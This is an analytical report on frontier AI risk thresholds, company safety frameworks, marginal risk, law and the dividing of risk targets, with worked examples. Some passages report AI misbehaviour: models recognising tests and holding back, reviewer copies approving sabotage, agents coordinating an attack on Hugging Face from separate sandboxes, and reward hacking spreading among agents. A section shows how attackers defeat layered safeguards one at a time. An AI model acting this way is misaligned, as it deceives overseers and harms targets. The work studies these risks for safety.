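Existing safety rules lead to such different risk thresholds that a developer may reasonably prefer a limit that doesn't depend on a probability, such as a capability threshold. For example, a developer might have to add safeguards once a model can break into a well-protected network on its own.

The main argument for capability thresholds is that people can test whether a model has crossed them. Suppose a developer claims that its model adds 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a catastrophe. Ten years without a catastrophe would fit the claim, but that record would also be 90% likely if the true figure were 1 in 100. Now suppose the developer sets a threshold at solving half of all hacking tasks of a certain kind, and the model solves 120 out of 200. Its true success rate is between about 53% and 67%, with 95% confidence, so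 it has crossed the threshold. The test might take a few days, and a government institute could repeat it.

Misuse is also harder to predict than mechanical failure because an attacker looks for another route when a developer blocks one. The probability of an attack depends on how many people want to carry one out, what they know and how defenders respond.

### Doubts about the comparison with aviation and nuclear power

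At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, the OECD and the UK AI Security Institute discussed thresholds with AI developers and representatives of the nuclear and aviation industries. According to the OECD's *Insights from the AI Action Summit*, participants thought it would be hard to use probabilities as those industries do, for two reasons. Frontier models are new and keep changing, so there are few past incidents to learn from. They are also general-purpose, which makes it hard to foresee how people will use them.

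Some participants objected that nuclear power was still new when people began to discuss thresholds for it, which is a good reply to anyone who wants to wait for decades of data. But when advisers to American regulators proposed a limit on core melting in 1980, a detailed study of how reactors fail had been available for five years. A reactor also does one job and keeps roughly the same design for decades, whereas an AI developer may replace a model within months.

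The participants thought thresholds were useful when somebody could assess a system against them, which favours capability thresholds. Several added that translating a risk threshold into a capability threshold is difficult, and Koessler and colleagues' proposal depends on that step.

### What the companies' thresholds specify

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as the current version on 2 December. It has four thresholds:

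- models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education to make chemical or biological weapons
- models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind, with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19
- AI systems with enough access and skill to commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely
- models that could automate or dramatically speed up research in sensitive fields, including AI itself

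For the weapons thresholds, Anthropic thinks a developer should make a strong argument that people won't become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. It doesn't give a number for "significantly". It presents these standards as recommendations for the whole industry, which it can't promise to follow alone.

Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed to keeping the absolute risk from its models acceptable, whatever its competitors did. It dropped this commitment because, if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. It announced at the time that its new risk reports would "quantify risk across all our deployed models". The headings of its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describe the risks in words such as "low" and "very unlikely".

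OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself. It uses two capability levels. A High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical one could open unprecedented routes. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began rewriting the framework after its Astra model neared the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI was still applying the framework to Astra in September.

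The safety organisation SaferAI compared the frameworks of 12 companies, including the 2025 versions from Google DeepMind and Meta. The results appear in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). The table combines that study with Anthropic's current policy:

| Company | Example of a threshold | Amount of harm | Acceptable probability |
|---|---|---|---|
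| Anthropic (2026) | Replacing scarce weapons experts | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Not stated |
| OpenAI (2025) | Opening a new route to severe harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Reaching a "critical capability level" | "Severe harm", not defined | Not stated |
| Meta (2025) | Uniquely enabling an automated break-in to a well-protected company network | Described in words | Not stated |

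OpenAI therefore comes closest to setting a risk threshold, but a risk threshold also needs a probability, and OpenAI doesn't give one. Google DeepMind explicitly sets no acceptance criteria for the risk that a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend, because it considers its thresholds for that risk exploratory.

### How SaferAI scored the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. One or two researchers gave the initial scores, and two others reviewed all of them.

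Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. Cohere scored lowest, with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice found on every criterion would have scored 54%.

One criterion is whether a company states, at least in words, the most risk it will accept. Meta scored 75% for listing the catastrophes it wants to prevent, while Google DeepMind scored 10%. No company scored above 10% on a stricter criterion, which requires a limit combining probability and severity. xAI had named an amount of harm, more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but no probability. None of the companies documented how it had decided what risk to accept.

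The scores measure what companies promise in their frameworks, not what they do or whether it works. Anthropic's score is for a policy it has since replaced. Anyone who thinks nobody can estimate these probabilities will also reject the criterion that requires them.

But other low scores are a problem even for defenders of capability thresholds. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less for defining their thresholds in numbers. Many used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without explaining how much help counts as meaningful. If the advantage of capability thresholds is that people can test them, thresholds this vague lose most of that advantage. No company set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse either, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions).

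### Knowing when a model has crossed the line

The method worked fairly well for OpenAI's Astra model. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. After more tests, it concluded in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model had. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. Under OpenAI's framework, reaching the Critical level meant that the model needed stronger safeguards.

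Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is much harder to test. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, and looks likely to accelerate further. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so if a normal year's progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power, a year at double speed would be equivalent to about an 81-fold increase.

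To apply this threshold, Anthropic has to estimate how fast AI would have progressed without help from AI. It admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low. But it thinks the models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

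On 10 November Anthropic told American financial regulators that it had met the research threshold. As Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on observations of current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model probably hadn't met the threshold. The statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other the company's expected progress, but outsiders can't test models that don't exist yet.

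Capability tests are better at showing that a model is dangerous than at showing that it is safe. A model that completes a dangerous task has shown that it can do it, but one that fails may lack the ability, have held back or have needed better tools. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that frontier models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in evaluations.

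### Added risk, and what it is added to

Many developers also judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to a chosen baseline. Koessler and colleagues usually prefer this measure where AI worsens an existing danger such as cyberattacks, because criminals would attack companies even without AI. They want developers to state the increase in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in fatal heart attacks would mean far more deaths than a 5% rise in fatal shark attacks.

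The case for marginal risk is that a release decision should depend on how much risk the release adds. If an open-weight model, which anyone can download, offers only abilities that are already cheap and easy to get, blocking its release protects almost nobody. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* would therefore base the scrutiny of a model on how it compares with the best closed models. A model that surpasses them would get the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, while one well behind would need only a simplified check.

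In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi and colleagues compare this approach with GAMAB, the French rule that a new transport system must be at least as safe as the existing one. A new metro line usually replaces an old one, so the old line's risk disappears, whereas a new AI model usually adds its risk to that of the models already in use. GAMAB also allows no overall increase in risk, while a company that relies on marginal risk may accept any increase it considers small.

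Ziosi and colleagues found that developers use several baselines, including human performance, the world at an earlier date, the company's previous model and competitors' models. They cite a warning by Alaga and Chen (2025) about a "boiling frog" effect, in which the total risk rises unnoticed because the baseline keeps moving. Suppose a release may add at most 0.5 percentage points to the yearly chance of a major attack, and each new model adds 0.4:

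| Release | Yearly chance of an attack | Added since the previous release | Added since before the first release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first | 1.0% | | |
| First | 1.4% | 0.4 points, passes | 0.4 points, passes |
| Second | 1.8% | 0.4 points, passes | 0.8 points, fails |
| Third | 2.2% | 0.4 points, passes | 1.2 points, fails |
| Fourth | 2.6% | 0.4 points, passes | 1.6 points, fails |

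Every model passes when the baseline is the previous release, although the total risk has more than doubled. Only one passes when it is compared with the world before the first release.

Comparing a model with competitors' models can go wrong even faster. Suppose two companies each plan to release a model that would raise the chance of an attack from 1% to 2%, and that having both models would help attackers no more than having one. Each company can argue that its model adds no risk because the other's is coming anyway. If both release, the risk doubles without either company exceeding its limit. Koessler and colleagues warn that counting competitors' expected models could make companies reckless in this way.

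A fixed baseline prevents the drift. Anthropic uses one in its threshold for new weapons, which a model crosses if it could replace experts whom a team limited to the best AI models of 2023 would have needed. But a company with a fixed baseline may have to withhold a useful model even though a rival has already released an equally dangerous one. A single company can't avoid this, but a regulator could by setting one limit on the total risk from all developers.

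The problem is worse for open-weight models because a company can't recall downloaded copies the way it can withdraw a model from its own servers. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore opposes judging each open-weight release against the previous one, which would make every increase in risk the permanent starting point for the next.

Stelling and colleagues found marginal-risk clauses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks. Under the version they examined, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if a competitor had developed the same dangerous capability without equivalent protection. In its current policy, Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total risk. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term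 Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the risk report.

But the policy still depends heavily on competitors. Anthropic commits to delaying a highly capable model, if necessary, when it has a clear lead or when all its close rivals have strong safety measures. The pressure to release is likely to be greatest when a close rival has weak safety measures, and in that case Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause but does not commit to a delay.

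### What the law requires

Companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code requires them to decide in advance which risks they will accept. For each serious risk, they must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, and they may add estimates of the risk itself.

Ziosi and colleagues explain that companies must also include a safety margin. It should allow for models that improve after the assessment, tests that don't bring out a model's full ability, and users who get around safeguards. They found that companies often omit it. The code accepts risk estimates in several forms, from a probability range paired with a range of damage in euros to a single word such as "moderate". A company can therefore comply without stating a probability.

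California's law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. The law defines a catastrophic risk partly by the amount of harm from a single incident: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It doesn't set a maximum probability. A company that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. New York's RAISE Act also builds on the companies' frameworks, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

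In aviation, the regulator decides how often a catastrophic failure may happen, whereas these AI rules mostly let developers set their own limits and then hold them to those limits. This gives companies a reason to be vague, because a precise promise is easier to break and a court can more easily tell when a company has broken it.

### The risk behind a capability threshold

Critics object that a capability threshold is an unquantified risk threshold, because a company that releases every model below a certain capability level has accepted whatever risk those models bring. Stelling and colleagues argue that companies without a stated risk limit still set one through their choice of safeguards, and that this makes the limit hard for outsiders to examine.

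Suppose 1,000 people a year try to make a biological weapon, each with a 1 in a million chance of success. A model just below the threshold raises each person's chance to 1 in 100,000. The yearly chance of a successful attack rises from 0.1% to 1%, so the company has accepted an extra 0.9 percentage points of risk, whether or not anyone there has calculated it.

Defenders of capability thresholds can reply that nobody knows the number, so the company isn't concealing it. If anywhere from 100 to 10,000 people could be trying, the added risk could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 9 percentage points, and a risk limit of 1 point wouldn't settle whether to release the model. A numerical limit also still requires a value judgement about how much risk is acceptable, and participants at the Paris summit warned that a number can make that judgement harder to see. A capability threshold implies that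 some deaths are acceptable, as a speed limit does, but it limits something that people can measure.

This is a good defence of using capability thresholds to decide on releases, but it doesn't justify keeping quiet about the risk they allow. Governments count road deaths and can lower a speed limit if there are too many. An AI developer can't wait to count catastrophes, but it could publish the range of 0.1 to 9 points and the assumptions behind it. Outsiders could then object that 9 points is far too much, or that the company has underestimated the number of attackers.

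Publishing the assumptions would also show when a threshold is out of date. If the number of people trying to make a weapon rose from 1,000 to 5,000, the same threshold would allow about five times the risk, even if no model had changed. Ten of the 12 companies in SaferAI's assessment scored 10% or less for monitoring such changes.

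## Whether a frontier AI risk target can be divided

Suppose governments agreed that the chance of an AI catastrophe should be at most 1 in a million a year, the same figure as HSE's lower limit for individual risk. Before engineers could use this target, somebody would have to divide it among developers, then among the ways a model could cause a catastrophe, and finally among the safeguards against each.

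### Ten developers and 200 releases

The simplest method is to give everyone an equal share. If ten developers each release 20 models a year, and any one of the 200 could cause a catastrophe, an OR gate joins them and their budgets must add up to the limit:

(1 × 10⁻⁶) ÷ (10 × 20) = 5 × 10⁻⁹

Each release may then add at most 5 in a billion to the yearly risk, assuming every model leaves service after a year. If models stayed in use for five years, 1,000 would be in use at once, and each could add only 1 in a billion. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model, so the number in use would keep growing and each model's share would keep shrinking.

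Equal shares also treat a minor update like a major new model. A regulator could give larger shares to models with more users, but this would favour the biggest companies. It couldn't base shares on past failure rates, because no model has yet caused a catastrophe. It could let developers trade their shares, as companies trade pollution permits, so that those who can reduce risk cheaply make most of the reductions. But a regulator can measure pollution, while it would have only an estimate of a model's risk. A developer could then lower its estimate without lowering the risk, and sell the share it appeared to have saved.

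Aviation avoids this problem because its limits apply per flight hour. A new manufacturer doesn't reduce anyone else's allowance, although more flying does mean more accidents. Under a limit on the total chance of a catastrophe, every new developer reduces the others' allowances, and one that ignores the limit can use up the whole allowance. Suppose nine developers each keep to their 1 in 10 million, while the tenth, in a country outside the agreement, runs a risk of 1 in 10,000. The total is about 100 times the limit, and would remain so even if the other nine shut down.

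Adding up the developers' risks can also give the wrong total. In the earlier example of two rival models, either model alone would add one percentage point to the chance of an attack, and both together would still add only one. Summing their separate risks gives two points, twice the true figure. Shapley values would assign half a point to each developer. If a third company then released an equivalent model, each developer's figure would fall to a third of a point, even though none of them had improved their safeguards.

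No regulator has authority over every developer, so it is unclear who would assign the shares. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed who should estimate the risks. Some participants wanted developers to build the first risk models and outside evaluators to check them. They also saw some appeal in a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which combines the results of many independent models, though they warned that governments can put pressure on it. But the IPCC only assesses climate change and doesn't tell countries how much they may emit, whereas a body that divided a risk limit would need the power to tell each developer how much risk it may create.

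### From a hazard to a harm

Each developer would next have to divide its share among scenarios. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes risk modelling as laying out the steps that lead from a hazard to a harm, then estimating how likely and how harmful each scenario is.

One of their examples is an event tree, which, unlike a fault tree, works forwards from a first event. In this case, a developer releases a model without enough safeguards, and the model can design convincing phishing schemes. The tree branches on whether anyone adapts the model for attacks, whether existing defences detect the new method, and whether an attack gets into critical infrastructure. The outcomes range from minor disruption to widespread power failure.

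Touzet and colleagues diagram loss of control with the critical event, people losing effective control of a powerful AI agent, in the middle. One side lists possible causes, such as a model that improves itself rapidly or only appears to share its developers' goals, and barriers such as limits on the model's computing power. The other side lists the consequences and barriers such as an internationally coordinated shutdown.

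They also cite a formula by Wisakanto and colleagues for turning such a chain into a number:

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given the capability) × P(harm, given misuse)

Multiplying is valid here even if the steps are linked, because each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. With invented values of 50%, 2% and 1 in 1,000, the result is 1 in 100,000, so this one scenario would carry ten times the risk allowed for the whole industry.

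Budgets for separate scenarios keep total risk within the limit only if the list of scenarios is complete. Jackson and colleagues warn that many current risk models may give only a lower bound on risk, because they cover a fraction of what could go wrong. Showing that risk is below a limit requires an upper bound. Coverage is incomplete even in cybersecurity, which has established catalogues of attack methods, and loss of control has no historical cases. A regulator could reserve half the budget for unlisted scenarios, but it would have no way to check that half was enough.

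### A worked model of ransomware

The most detailed published attempt to put numbers on such steps comes from Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Led by researchers at SaferAI, they built nine models of cyberattacks. One concerns criminal gangs of about ten people who break into companies with 75 to 250 employees, copy their files, encrypt the originals and demand a ransom. These are the main inputs for attackers who get no useful help from AI:

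| Input | Low (5th percentile) | Best estimate | High (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Average ransom per successful attack | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $300,000 | $650,000 | $1.5 million |

An attack succeeds only if every step does, from getting into the network to encrypting the files. Multiplying the best estimates for the steps gives a 6.4% chance of success, so the expected damage is

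10 × 200 × 0.064 × $815,000 ≈ $100 million a year

Several of these inputs are based on guesses. To estimate the number of gangs, Murray and colleagues assumed there were 700 ransomware groups and individuals, then multiplied this by the estimated shares that work in gangs of ten, attack companies of this size, both steal and encrypt data, and get in through software flaws. They estimated the number of attempts in three ways, getting 150 from how much work a gang can do, 350 from past successes, and 400 from the income a gang might need to stay motivated, and settled on 200.

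They then asked nine cybersecurity experts how the inputs would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve hacking tasks up to a given difficulty. Each expert made 50 estimates, one for each of ten inputs at five difficulty levels. For each one, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence in that range. The experts revised their answers after a discussion led by experienced forecasters. A computer then drew thousands of random values from the experts' ranges and multiplied them to get a distribution of yearly damage.

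The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of gangs, than about probabilities. One expert, who seems to have overlooked the baseline, gave a figure for attackers with AI that was a third of the figure for attackers without it.

Murray and colleagues also had a language model play five kinds of expert and published detailed percentiles for its answers. With AI as capable as the best systems of late 2025, the most likely damage in these estimates was $103 million a year. The 5th percentile was $9 million and the 95th was $1.7 billion, about 200 times as much. The human experts predicted much larger increases in damage from AI, in some cases more than ten times as large.

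If this scenario had a budget of $100 million a year, these results couldn't show whether attackers would exceed it. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures and consider the model more useful for comparisons, such as finding which step of an attack AI makes easier.

Ransomware is also a common crime with years of records, so catastrophes that have never happened should be harder to estimate. In a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), the same group points out that the lack of recent biological attacks at least puts an upper bound on that risk. But the bound is weak, because by the rule of three, 30 years without an attack would rule out only rates above about 1 in 10 a year, 100,000 times the limit to be divided.

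### Multiplying the parts or asking for the total

Some critics would rather show experts a new AI model and ask how much damage attackers will do with it in a year. The experts can then allow for effects that the multiplication leaves out. If AI doubles the success rate and the higher profits attract twice as many gangs, the damage quadruples, but a calculation with a fixed number of gangs predicts only a doubling. Heavy losses might also lead companies to spend more on security, which would reduce the damage. The critics add that experts who agree on every input but disagree on the total must disagree about how to combine the inputs. In that case, the modellers' choice of formula hides the most important disagreement.

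The modellers reply that experts find narrow questions easier to answer, and they cite older research in which breaking a question down improved the estimates. Experts who are asked for a total may each have a different kind of attack in mind, which makes their disagreement hard to interpret. A total also doesn't show where the risk comes from. The modellers accept that their inputs are not independent, but modelling the links between them would require more estimates from experts. Jackson and colleagues note that ten inputs have 45 pairs that could be linked. They also warn that very detailed models can give a false sense of accuracy when the data are poor.

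Multiplying inputs compounds the experts' errors more when those errors have a common cause. Suppose each of ten inputs is wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the errors are independent, some inputs are too high and others too low, and the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 3.6. If the experts underestimate AI in general, all ten inputs are too low, and the product is too low by a factor of 58.

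The critics have the better argument if the aim is to judge whether the total risk is too high. But nobody can derive a failure rate for a safeguard from a single figure for total damage, so dividing a target still requires a model that breaks the risk into parts. It makes sense to ask for both a direct estimate from experts and one calculated from the model. If the experts' estimate is ten times the calculated one, something important is probably missing from the model.

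### Attackers who learn

Suppose a developer's risk target allows one dangerous request in a million to succeed. The developer trains the model to refuse such requests, uses a classifier (a separate program that looks for dangerous content) to block them, and has a monitoring team close suspicious accounts. If each of these three safeguards misses 1 dangerous request in 100 and the misses are independent, one in a million gets past all three.

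Touzet and colleagues use phishing to explain why this kind of calculation fails. An attacker whose first 100 attempts fail uses what they learned to design the next one, so the attempts are neither independent nor equally likely to succeed.

The same applies to the three safeguards. Someone who tries requests at random would need about a million attempts on average. But attackers who can tell which safeguard stopped them, and can reuse whatever got past the others, can defeat the safeguards one at a time, with about 100 attempts for each, or 300 in total. A developer can make this harder by hiding which safeguard blocked a request and by closing accounts quickly. But once somebody publishes a working method, others can succeed on their first attempt until the developer fixes the weakness.

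Murray and colleagues left safeguards out of their models and assumed that attackers have full use of the AI. They suggest adding a factor later for the probability that an attacker gets around the safeguards. If only one gang in 100 managed this, the factor would cut the additional damage from AI a hundredfold. But if that gang sold its method to the other 99, the factor would rise to nearly 100%.

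### Copies that fail together

Developers also use AI models to check the work of other AI models. Suppose an agent sabotages 1 task in 10,000, and a second copy of the same model reviews its work and misses 1 act of sabotage in 100. If these failures are independent, multiplying the rates gives one undetected act in a million tasks. But both copies have the same weights (the numbers that a model learns in training), so whatever led one to sabotage the task may lead the other to approve it. The true rate of undetected sabotage could then be close to 1 in 10,000.

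A second copy of the same model is still useful for catching random mistakes. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so two copies often make different small mistakes. They are much more likely to share a mistake that comes from their training. A model from another company is a better reviewer, though it may have learned from much of the same text.

A reviewer's failure may also be hard to notice. MIRI's review, written by an engineer, distinguishes evident failures, such as a flat tyre, from hidden ones, such as a flat spare. A reviewer that no longer detects sabotage gives the same reports as a working one that has no sabotage to detect. The engineer warns that training a model to pass tests for deception can also make it better at deceiving, which turns an evident failure into a hidden one.

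An incident in July 2026 suggests that AI agents can fail together even when developers try to keep them apart. OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over several days. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they used an unauthorised message board to coordinate the attack. Ryan Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, reports that about 1,200 agents used the board, all running in separate sandboxes (computing environments meant to isolate them).

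Agents can also influence each other while working as intended in a team. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Sumer Vaid, 2026) found that agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate get away with it. Suppose two agents each cheat on 1% of tasks when they work alone. If they were independent, both would cheat on 1 task in 10,000. If the second agent instead cheats half the times it sees the first one cheat, both cheat on 1 task in 200.

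Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning AI Teams* that agents in teams checked less and ignored problems more often than agents working alone. Adding a reviewer can therefore make the first agent less careful. The effect depends on how developers organise the team, since putting one agent in charge of safety helped.

The FAA counts failures as one until the manufacturer shows they are independent. The same rule would suit AI agents. All copies of a model would count as one component with one budget, and a developer would get no credit for having copies check each other until it had measured how often they fail together.

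### What a measured miss rate covers

A developer can still set and test error budgets for some safeguards. Suppose people send a model 10,000 requests a year for help with weapons, and the budget allows ten to get through. The classifier can then miss at most 1 in 1,000, and a test on 3,000 representative requests would support that figure if the classifier missed none. The developer can repeat the test for every new version, and an outside evaluator can check it.

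The result covers only requests like those in the test. Attackers look for wording that a classifier will miss, whereas pedestrians don't choose their clothes to evade a detector. If attackers find such wording and share it, the miss rate for real attacks could approach 100% while the test score stayed the same.

A developer can allow for this by measuring how long it takes people to break the safeguards. Suppose hired attackers spend 4,000 hours trying and never succeed. By the rule of three, equally skilled attackers would succeed at most about once in 1,300 hours. If real attackers spend 100,000 hours a year, they could still succeed as many as 75 times a year. This measure accounts for what attackers learn as they go, but it underestimates the risk if real attackers are more skilled or share their results.

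Neither measure limits the chance of a catastrophe. Someone whose request the classifier blocks can try another company's model, use an open-weight one, or split a dangerous project into questions that each look harmless. A classifier for weapons requests also doesn't protect against a model that acts harmfully without being asked.

Other parts of a risk model can also use measurements. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking individual steps against controlled trials, such as those that measure how much an AI model helps novice hackers. A switch that cuts the power to a data centre can have an ordinary hardware failure rate, as long as the AI system cannot interfere with it.

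The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme offers an alternative to dividing a target when a hazard is too severe to leave to an estimate. It certifies that submarines will stay watertight and can recover from flooding. Touzet and colleagues explain that the programme accepts only verifiable evidence, such as measurements and test results, and so excludes probability estimates. They want similar guarantees against the worst risks from AI, and probability estimates for the rest. Developers can't yet give such guarantees, because a model's behaviour comes from training rather than from a design that engineers can inspect.
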